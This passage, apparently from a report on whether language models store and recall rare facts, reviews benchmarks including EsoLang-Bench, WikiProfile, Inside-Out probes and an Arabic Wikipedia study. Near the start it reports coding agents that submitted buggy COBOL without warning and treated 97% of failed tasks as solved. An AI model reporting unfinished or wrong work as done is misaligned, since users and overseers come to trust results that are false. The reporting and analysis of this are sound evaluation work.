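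Many of the failures had little to do with facts about the language. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125. The program still ran and passed 24 of its 29 tests. A model could make that mistake even with perfect recall of the COBOL manual. The agent also gave no warning, and in 97% of failures the agent treated the task as solved.

### Working from a manual

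People design esoteric languages as jokes or puzzles, and hardly anyone uses them for real work. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on five of them because they rarely appear in training data. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can cross in several directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda has functions but no variables, and a program in Shakespeare looks like the script of a play.

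The researchers wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and had five models solve them in each language. A solution had to pass six tests. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In the esoteric languages, the best result was 9 out of 80 (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved anything beyond the 20 easiest problems. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average.

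Every prompt in this test included a full description of the language, so the test doesn't measure what models remember about obscure languages. The Brainfuck manual is about two pages long, and a model that fails with it in the prompt is not failing because it can't remember what the eight commands do. Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores to a lack of training data, which may well be part of the explanation, since training builds skill as well as memory. Another difficulty is that the languages are designed to be hard to write.

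In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave coding agents several of the same problem sets. Each agent could run its programs any number of times before submitting up to three solutions per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow. The table adds the number of public projects tagged with each language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code; Python has 684,596.

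| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score in EsoLang-Bench | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% over the four languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Weaker agents did much worse, down to 11.3% for Kimi K2.5. These results, which appeared in June 2026, already make EsoLang-Bench's 11.2% obsolete as a limit on what models can do with an unfamiliar language.

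Rarity explains little of the variation in scores among these five languages. In EsoLang-Bench, models did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer projects than Brainfuck, and worst in Whitespace, which has more than Befunge-98. The score of zero in Whitespace may be partly due to the test. Sharma and Chopra note that the language normally ignores visible characters, but their interpreter rejected programs that contained them, and models kept adding introductions and formatting marks. An agent can avoid this problem by writing a short script that prints only the required spaces and tabs.

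The strongest agents used the same idea, metaprogramming, in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. They wrote a Python program that output a program in the target language. In Python, an agent can name each memory cell and reuse code that prints a number, while in Brainfuck it has to track every cell by position. On one early problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. JavaScript worked almost as well as Python, and so did Rust for GPT-5.4.

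The two studies together give four scores for GPT-5.4 on the same 80 Brainfuck problems:

| Conditions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Manual only, one attempt | 2 |
| Manual and up to five rounds of test results | 5 |
| Coding agent that has to write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Coding agent that may use metaprogramming | 79 |

The model had a description of the language every time, so the rise from 2 to 79 comes from tools, feedback and method, and tells us almost nothing about recall. (To prevent metaprogramming, the researchers took away the agents' general access to the command line, which may account for some of the gap between 29 and 79.)

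In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents a written summary of the successful strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with the summary, the same number as without it. It solved 64 when they also gave it a small library of Python code for building Brainfuck programs, which contained no solutions to the problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. Sonnet had the rules of the language and a description of what to do, but without the library it couldn't build the code that many of the problems required.

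### What code can reveal about a stored fact

Of these tests, first attempts at COBOLEval come closest to measuring recall, because the model has to supply most of COBOL's rules from memory. But the score also depends on whether the model can apply all those rules at once. Suppose a program depends on 20 rules, and a model that can answer a question about any one of them correctly still has a 5% chance of misapplying each when it writes the program. If the errors are independent, it will get the whole program right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

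Fluent code is also weak evidence that a model knows a language's obscure details, because most programs never use them. A model can write correct loops with `$ORDER` without having stored anything about `$NEXT`. Passing the tests also shows only that the code works on the interpreter that ran it. Sharma and Chopra print a Shakespeare program containing the line "You are 72.", which they say their interpreter accepts. Their follow-up study, written with a third author, includes a manual that describes the same line as invalid. A model that has learned one version of the rules may write working code and still answer a question about the other version incorrectly.

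Code tests also reveal little about when models say they don't know something. EsoLang-Bench's prompts tell the model to reply only with code, so a model that doesn't know a rule has to guess. Factual knowledge tests that let the model decline to answer, such as AA-Omniscience, avoid this problem.

A code question can still test recall if the answer depends on a single fact that the prompt doesn't supply. For example, a tester could show a model a loop that uses `$NEXT` and stops when the result is -1, and ask what happens if the array has an entry numbered -1. The loop stops there, even if more entries follow. A correct explanation shows that the model can recall the flaw, or at least work it out from the code.

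## WikiProfile and Inside-Out: facts a model holds but does not state

A chatbot that can't answer a question about `$NEXT` may still have stored the answer. A tester can check by giving the model the text that usually surrounds the fact and seeing whether the model produces the fact. A researcher with access to the model's weights can also look for signs of the fact in its hidden states, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Studies of both kinds have found facts that models seem to hold but don't state, though researchers disagree about how much more the hidden states reveal.

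### How WikiProfile tests a fact

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, the benchmark behind their findings on rare facts, from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each of its 2,150 facts connects two things named in the text. One of their examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A direct question asks for whichever of the two comes later in the text, here the club, and a reverse question asks for the other. Every fact has ten tasks, which for Oasis would look like this:

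| Task | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | A passage about the band's early days that stops just before the club's name | The Boardwalk |
| Question in context | The same passage, then a question about the first gig | The Boardwalk |
| Direct question, in two wordings | "Where did Oasis play their first show?" | The Boardwalk |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | Oasis |
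| Multiple-choice version of each of the four questions | The question and four options | As above |

The completion task and the question in context measure encoding. The passage is typically about 100 words long and resembles what the model read in pretraining. The model has to answer without thinking, which gives it less chance to work the answer out. It attempts each task eight times, and its score is the share of gradable answers that are correct.

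A model counts as encoding the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It counts as knowing the fact only if its grade is above 0.5 on all four of the direct and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues reason that reproducing a fact once under favourable conditions is enough to show that the model has stored it. They expect a model that knows the fact to answer correctly however the question is worded and in either direction.

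They ask the four questions with and without thinking, which leads to five profiles. The figures are percentages of facts.

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Fails with the passage and without it | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Succeeds with the passage, but fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
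| Direct recall | Succeeds with the passage and on all four questions without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Succeeds with the passage, but on all four questions only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | Fails with the passage, but succeeds on all four questions with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last profile, a model might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there, and combine the two facts.

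Among 13 models, which together gave more than four million answers, the strongest encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing model size from 1 billion to 27 billion weights reduces encoding failures from 85% to 23% but raises recall failures from 13% to 32%, because the larger model encodes many more facts that it can fail to recall.

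### Rare facts and reversed questions

Gemini 3 Pro recalls popular facts better than rare ones, but thinking narrows the gap. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. The model still recalled only about 83% of its rare facts, compared with 96% of its popular ones.

Reversing a question also makes recall harder. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74%. Thinking cut that gap from nine points to two.

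The gap disappears when models only have to recognise the answer in a list of options. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed multiple-choice questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link between band and club in a form that works in both directions, and that the difficulty is in recalling it.

This is reasonable evidence, but a model can also recognize the right answer from partial knowledge. A model that knows only that the Boardwalk was in Manchester can pick Oasis if the other three bands come from elsewhere. The researchers made the wrong options similar to the right one to make this less likely. Random guessing is a minor concern, because a model guessing among four options would get more than half of its eight answers right only about 3% of the time.

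### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes four out of four. This difference creates a gap between the two measures even if recall works well. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any single test, with or without the passage, and the tests are independent. It would meet the standard for encoding 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²) and the standard for knowing only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), a gap of 55 points that has nothing to do with storage.

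In practice, a model's results on different questions about the same fact tend to agree, so the distortion is smaller, and GPT-5's figures give a rough idea of its size. GPT-5 counts as knowing about 65% of its encoded facts under the full rule, but 83% if it only has to answer the two direct questions, so the reverse questions account for about half of the shortfall. The remaining 17% is probably a better estimate of how often GPT-5 stores a fact but can't produce it when asked in the ordinary direction, because both encoding tasks, like the direct questions, have the later item as their answer.

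Calderon and colleagues checked whether the cut-off of 0.5 matters. Even when they required a grade above 0.99, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts, and more than 10% of facts needed thinking. This check addresses the choice of cut-off, but not the difference between passing at least one test and passing all of them.

The passage may also help a model infer a fact that it has not stored. For example, a paragraph about a young Manchester band considerably narrows down the possible clubs. The researchers picked answers that are hard to guess from the preceding text, and Gemma 3 1B got only 14% of them with the same passages, so a weak model can rarely infer the answer from the text. A stronger model can infer more, and some of the 95–98% may be good guesses. Testing a model on passages about events after its training would show how often it guesses correctly.

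For anyone interested in M, the main limitation is still that these facts come from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other text, though the method should. Profiling a leading model on the whole benchmark costs about $500, but a programmer could run a small version by giving a chatbot the manual's entry on `$NEXT` up to the sentence that describes the flaw.

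WikiProfile also can't show how often models say "I don't know" about facts they have stored. Its prompts ask only for the answer, and the grade excludes replies that don't attempt one. If a model declined six times and answered correctly twice, it would still get a perfect grade of 1. Models rarely decline in this test, so its recall failures are mostly wrong answers. A chatbot that declines more readily might say "I don't know" in those cases.

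### Why thinking helps

Surprisingly, thinking helps models answer questions like where Oasis first played, which have no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in three models whose thinking could be switched on and off. They asked each question up to 100 times and measured the share of questions each model got right at least once. Thinking raised that share for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that need several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although the sets contained few multi-step questions.

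A model could improve on this measure just by making more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently with thinking on, which is evidence against that explanation for those models. Thinking also recovered 40–65% of the facts that these models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with under 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Most of the Gemma 3 models, which weren't trained to think and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent. Telling an older chatbot to think step by step may therefore make its answers more varied without improving its recall much.

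Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and found two reasons for the improvement. One is that generating text gives the model more computation before it answers. They replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on questions about entities such as people and companies. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then began to hurt. Real thinking worked better than any amount of filler.

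The other reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. The researchers extracted the facts that the model mentioned while thinking, removed those that repeated the question or stated its answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking. The right answer could still appear in the list if no statement tied it to the question, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the right name.

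On an M question, a model might first write down what it remembers about `$ORDER` and array entries, which could help it recall the flaw in `$NEXT`. It might also write down something false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each intermediate fact, and found that invented facts made a wrong final answer substantially more likely. A model that starts by describing how `NEXT` works in BASIC could easily give the wrong explanation for `$NEXT`.

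Training may improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not reason as well as they could about factual questions by default. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved their reasoning.

### How Inside-Out looks for unstated facts

WikiProfile counts a fact as stored only if the model can be brought to write it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model may hold without writing them at all. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question, they collect candidate answers, give each a score, and calculate

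*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

*K* is essentially the AUC for the candidate answers to a single question, except that ties count as failures. Under that scoring method, a model with a *K* of 1 fully knows the answer.

Three of the scores use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe's average *K* is higher than the best average among the other three scores, by more than chance would explain.

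One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
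| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Gemma usually answers this question with "BMW", but the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so it orders all eight pairs correctly. The term "full knowledge" overstates this result, because the probe gives even Volvo Buses less than a 50% chance of being right and scores Volvo only very slightly above BMW Group.

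The full study covered about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label an artist recorded for. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer if it wasn't among them. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions.

The probe had the highest *K* for every model on every type of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score (for example, 70% of pairs ranked correctly instead of 50%). The advantage ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

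On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. These included 9% of all questions where the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate once the researchers had added it to the list. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only those where the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Someone who repeats such a question to the chatbot has almost no chance of getting the right answer. The Arabic Wikipedia study below examines this problem for rare facts.

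The probe can't do much to fix this, because it can only choose among answers that the model generates. Picking the answer that the probe scored highest out of the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the 1,000.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that facts that seem hidden may surface in the right context. Their encoding test could check this. Completing a passage with an answer the model never gave in 1,000 attempts would be much stronger evidence that it stores the fact than a probe's ranking.

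### Whether probes find more than the output shows

The probe in *Inside-Out* learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the three output scores it was compared with had no such training. Several studies from 2026 examine how much of a probe's advantage remains in a stronger comparison.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models judge whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, replied "yes" every time, so its answers contained no information about validity. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but much of that information was also in the model's output probabilities. The gap between its probabilities for "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.887 with no training. The model favoured "yes" in every case, but more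 strongly when the conclusion was valid, so moving the cut-off between the two replies raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the version with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was only 0.008.

A trained disclaimer could work similarly. A chatbot might lean towards "I don't know" on every question about M, but less strongly when it can recall the fact. Its output probabilities would then give evidence of which facts it can recall, even if it always replied "I don't know".

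But a constant lean towards one reply can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*. *K* depends only on the order of the candidates, and shifting all their scores by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. The probe also beat a very similar signal, the probability of "True", which was the best of Gekhman and colleagues' three output scores.

Another of Villuri and colleagues' controls is a bigger problem for *Inside-Out*. A probe given only the conclusion still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when it also had the premises. Much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. A probe on factual answers might likewise score the right one higher partly because it is the well-formed name of a real company, while some of the model's wrong guesses are not.

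In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used material closer to an old manual. They gave models descriptions from two public catalogues, one of software weaknesses and one of hacking techniques, and asked for the matching codes. They counted an answer as an error if it contained a code that doesn't exist. A second task used multiple-choice questions about computer security.

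They first trained a combined classifier on everything except the hidden states, including the question, the answer's wording and format, output probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then measured how much adding the hidden states improved performance. The figures are AUCs.

| Task and model | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
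| Codes, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Codes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Llama often explained its choice, and the gain in the last row fell to 0.039 when the classifier could read the explanation as well.

On the codes, the hidden states alone gave an AUC of 0.944, but they added little. This comparison is unfair to the hidden states because the same codes could appear in the classifier's training and test data, so it could learn from the labels which codes exist. For Qwen, the code by itself was enough for an AUC of 0.983. That knowledge came from the researchers' catalogue and is little evidence of what the language model had stored. The multiple-choice results are more informative, and they show that the hidden states do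 add something.

Hidden states may have a clearer advantage before the model has stated its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this in a model that passes text through the same layers several times. After the first 48 fragments of a reply, hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that read the same text. However, only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, and across questions the hidden states did not outperform every method based on the visible text.

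Unlike *Inside-Out*, most of these studies test whether a probe can identify which of a model's answers are wrong. A probe can do that by detecting which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by training a second probe on another model's hidden states for the same questions. If the second probe predicts the first model's errors equally well, the signal is probably about the questions rather than anything only the first model knows.

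The 2026 results therefore make it likely that the 40% gap in *Inside-Out* would shrink if measured against a well-trained reader of the model's output, but they don't refute the paper. The probe studies used models with at most about 9 billion weights, so they leave open how much today's leading models hold but do not state. WikiProfile's evidence covers much larger models and doesn't depend on probes.

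Users of a commercial chatbot can't read its hidden states and often can't see its output probabilities. To test what it knows, they have to let it think before answering, reverse the question, or supply surrounding text. They must also check that any text they supply doesn't give the answer away.

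## The Arabic Wikipedia study: facts that repeated asking does not bring out

Repeating a question is the easiest way to look for a fact that a chatbot has failed to give. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, whose weights anyone can download, on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked each model about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. Most of the facts never appeared in the answers. The researchers never gave a model the text surrounding a fact, so their results don't show whether the models had stored the missing facts.

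### Known, weak and unknown facts

The facts concern Arab culture. For each fact, GLM-5.2, which was not tested, wrote an Arabic question and a separate English question, and recorded the sentence in the article that supports the answer. The five models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and gpt-oss-120B, where the number before "B" is the size in billions of weights. Qwen and gpt-oss generate reasoning before they answer by default, and the other three answered directly.

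Each fact got one of three labels for each model and language:

| Label | Share of answers that are right | Out of eight usable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Known | At least 75% | 6 to 8 |
| Weak | At least 25% but under 75% | 2 to 5 |
| Unknown | Under 25% | 0 or 1 |

"Unknown" therefore describes how the model answered, not what its weights contain.

A program graded each reply by searching it for the right answer or an accepted alternative, such as another spelling of a name. In a pilot with 200 facts, adding the alternatives raised the number counted as known in English from 6 to 30. The program also marked any hedged reply as wrong, even if it contained the right answer. That rule had little effect, because such replies turned up for at most 0.21% of unknown facts. But a bare "I don't know" contains no answer to find, and the researchers didn't push for an answer after one, so this check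 can't rule out that a model said "I don't know" about facts it knew.

To measure the program's errors, Aijaz and colleagues had other language models regrade 1,080 samples for each of four models. The estimated error rate ranged from 4.6% for Llama to 13.4% for gpt-oss-120B. Most errors were right answers the program had rejected, so the true shares of unknown facts are probably a few points lower than the published ones, especially for gpt-oss-120B. The reference answers look sound. In a check of 1,500, the supporting sentence contradicted none of them, though in 12.1% of cases it didn't fully settle the answer.

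### What eight attempts brought out

The share of unknown facts ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama in Arabic. The share was only a little lower for popular facts. For Gemma 4 12B in Arabic, it fell from 91% in the least-viewed tenth of the facts to 82% in the most-viewed tenth, and it was at least 58% for every model even on the most popular facts.

For between 91% and 98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight attempts was correct. This is partly due to the definition, since a fact with two right answers out of eight would have counted as weak, not unknown. Eight attempts can also miss a fact that a model produces occasionally. If each reply has a 5% chance of containing the fact, all eight will miss it 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Gekhman and colleagues found in *Inside-Out* that even 1,000 attempts may not be enough.

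For chatbot users, though, the result is fairly discouraging. When the researchers asked Gemma 4 12B about 5,004 of the facts again, 98.9% of the unknown ones were still unknown, and only one in 1,814 had become known. Even one wrong or hedged reply was informative. When a fact got one, the full set of eight replies gave it the label "unknown" 91–97% of the time, while a rule that calls every fact unknown would match the label 71–88% of the time.

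Larger models did better but still missed most of the facts. Gemma 4 31B knew 12.9% of them in Arabic, nearly twice the 6.5% of the 12B version, but 83% were still unknown to it. Qwen3.6 35B and the much larger gpt-oss-120B had nearly the same share unknown in Arabic, at 74.8% and 75.2%. *AraDynFact* (2026), a separate test of 17 models on Arabic Wikipedia, also found that larger general models scored highest. In that test, models built mainly for Arabic usually beat general models of similar size, which suggests that the training text matters too.

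Thinking also slightly raised the share of facts that Gemma 4 12B knew, from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. With gpt-oss-120B, the researchers compared three levels of effort on about 150,000 facts. Going from the lowest to the highest made the thinking about 20 times longer and raised the known share in Arabic from 11.5% to 16.1%. In English, the highest setting did slightly worse than the middle one. The results for the highest setting are less reliable because about half the replies ran out of space before the model had finished thinking.

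The small gain from thinking is some evidence that the models had not stored most of these facts. In WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered about half of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but few of those they hadn't stored. In the Arabic study, thinking turned a net of only about 3% of the facts that Gemma did not know into known ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies define knowing differently. Gekhman and colleagues also found in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking often helps more when a model has many attempts and needs only one success. Requiring six right answers out of eight does not capture that kind of improvement.

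### Shared gaps and the base rate

Aijaz and colleagues also compared which facts the models didn't know, using Jaccard overlap. This is the number of items in both of two sets, divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose two models face 100 facts, and leave out the "weak" label for simplicity:

| | Model B knows | Model B doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A knows | 12 | 8 | 20 |
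| Model A doesn't know | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Both models fail on 72 of the 88 facts that at least one fails on, an overlap of 0.82. They both get 12 of the 28 facts that at least one gets right, an overlap of 0.43.

The study's results are similar to the example. Between models of different families, the overlap was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for known ones. Much of that difference arises because two sets that each cover most of the facts must overlap. If the models in the example knew 20 facts each at random, they would both fail on about 64 and both know about 4, for overlaps of 0.67 and 0.11. The example's overlap in gaps is only 1.2 times that chance level, while its overlap in knowledge is nearly 4 times. In the study, these ratios were 1.1–1.6 for gaps and 5–12 for knowledge. Models therefore share a larger proportion of their gaps than of their knowledge,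 but the overlap in knowledge exceeds chance by a larger factor.

The same caution applies to using one model's gaps to predict another's. In the example, model B fails on 72 of the 80 facts that model A fails on, so predicting B's failures from A's is right 90% of the time. But predicting that B will fail on every fact is already right 80% of the time. Aijaz and colleagues report precision of 76–99%, which is 4–22 percentage points above the second model's overall failure rate. This improvement is real but modest, so a programmer can infer only a limited amount about one model from another's failures.

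The researchers suggest that the models share gaps because their training data has the same gaps. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Rare facts might be hard for any model to recall even if it has stored them, and all five models would fail on a badly worded question.

Agreement between models does not show that an answer is right either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models.

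### The same model hedges more in Arabic

The next table shows how often each model hedged on facts that it didn't know.

| Model | Hedged on unknown facts, Arabic | Hedged on unknown facts, English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |

A fact counts here if at least one of the eight replies contained a hedge, so Llama's 51.5% could mean that as few as 6% of its individual replies contained one.

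A model that reliably reported gaps in its knowledge would hedge on nearly all these facts in both languages. Llama hedged ten times as often in Arabic as in English, although the models did only modestly better in English. For 95% of the facts Llama didn't know in English, none of its eight replies included a disclaimer, so the lack of a disclaimer in English is very weak evidence that it knows the answer.

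When Llama says "I don't know" in Arabic, it will usually be right, but that alone doesn't show that the reply reflects what it knows. Llama didn't know 93% of the Arabic facts, so it would be right 93% of the time even if it gave that reply at random. Testing whether the reply is informative requires comparing how often Llama hedges on unknown facts with how often it hedges on known ones, and Aijaz and colleagues report only the rate for unknown facts.

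The study detected hedges with a list of 13 Arabic and English phrases, which may fit one language better than the other and could explain part of the gap between them. But other studies have found similar differences. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and prompted them to express how sure they were. GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese replies and about 4% of its English ones, although its accuracy was similar in the two languages (77% in Japanese and 81% in English). Japanese speakers also hedge more than English speakers, so the model was probably following the habits of each language.

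How often a model declines to answer can also vary with the language of the question. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports that the Arabic-focused model Fanar-2-27B answered about 48% of questions correctly in both Arabic and English, but left 30.3% unattempted in Arabic and 21.9% in English. Training may be one cause. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), adapting models to a particular language made them abstain more in that language, on both solvable and unsolvable maths problems.

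If the language a question is written in can change how often a model hedges, the question's subject may too. A model may therefore hedge more on questions about M than on questions about Python, because M looks more obscure.

### Why the results differ from WikiProfile

In WikiProfile, the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts tested, while in the Arabic Wikipedia study most facts were unknown to every model. Both findings can be true because the studies differ in three ways.

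One difference is that WikiProfile's highest figures come from GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which are much stronger than any model in the Arabic study. The closest match in size is between Gemma 3 12B in WikiProfile and the newer Gemma 4 12B in the Arabic study. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B had stored 63.8% of the facts they tested.

The two studies also used different kinds of facts. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia facts that models were likely to have stored, so they could measure storage even in small models. They used web search to discard questions with more than one plausible answer. Aijaz and colleagues chose facts about Arab culture as a hard case.

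The most important difference is that WikiProfile supplies the passage leading up to the answer when it tests storage. Gemma 3 12B could complete the passage for 63.8% of the facts, but without the passage, and without thinking, it met the standard for knowing only 23.8%. Questions alone would therefore have understated how much it had stored. Gemma 4 12B's 10% in English is much closer to 23.8% than to 63.8%, and it may well have stored some of the facts it never produced.

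Aijaz and colleagues argue that the unknown facts are missing from the models, because eight attempts rarely produced the answer and a probe could separate known from unknown facts before the model had generated any text, with an AUC of 0.89–0.95. But both results would also be likely if the models had stored the facts and couldn't retrieve them. The probe may detect that recall is about to fail without showing why. The researchers partly concede this: "Whether storage gap or irrecoverable extraction, it is real for any practical purpose." Yet the distinction can matter in practice, because a programmer who has part of an old manual can supply the surrounding text, which might help a model recall a fact it has stored.

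These models probably never stored most of the unknown facts. The models are fairly small, the facts are rare, and thinking recovered few of them. It is much less clear how large a minority they had stored.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The most direct test would give the same five models the article text that leads up to each unknown answer and ask them to complete it without thinking. The tester would need a control for guessing, such as similar passages about events after the models' training. If a model completes a share *c* of the unknown facts and a share *g* of the controls, a rough estimate of the share it has stored is

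stored share = (*c* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With *c* at 30% and *g* at 10%, the estimate is 22%. This assumes that the two sets of passages are equally easy to guess from, and that a model always completes a fact it has stored. If a model sometimes fails to complete a stored fact, the true share is higher. The tester would also require an answer whenever a model declined to give one. Running GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on the same facts would show how much of the disagreement with WikiProfile comes from the choice of models.

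A failure to complete the passage would still leave open whether the model had ever seen the fact. For that, the tester needs a model with public training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used OLMo 2 and searched its training text for the names of people, places and other entities, including some that appear exactly once. For rare facts, they report that probes on the hidden states scored 84% while the model's answers were right only 54% of the time, a gap that narrowed in larger models. But finding a name in the training text doesn't show that the text states the fact in question, and their questions were multiple choice, which tests recognition. A stricter version would search for the fact itself and then use the passage test:

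| | Completes the passage | Doesn't complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text states the fact | Probably stored, if the rate is well above the controls | Seen but not stored, or stored and still out of reach |
| Training text doesn't state it | A guess or an inference | Never learned |

The unreachable facts would be those in the upper left that the model can't give when asked an ordinary question. OLMo 2's training text is mostly English, so the tester would need rare facts from English sources, and old programming manuals would be a reasonable place to find them.

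## Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and ConfabQA: how models come to say "I don't know"

Two models can know about the same amount and still differ widely in how often they say "I don't know". Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested two small open models on samples of PopQA. Both answered about 16% of the questions correctly, but Llama 3.2 3B declined 63% of them and Qwen3-1.7B declined under 2%. Post-training probably accounts for most of this difference, so what an "I don't know" reveals depends partly on how the developer trained the model to say it.

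### Models with no assistant training

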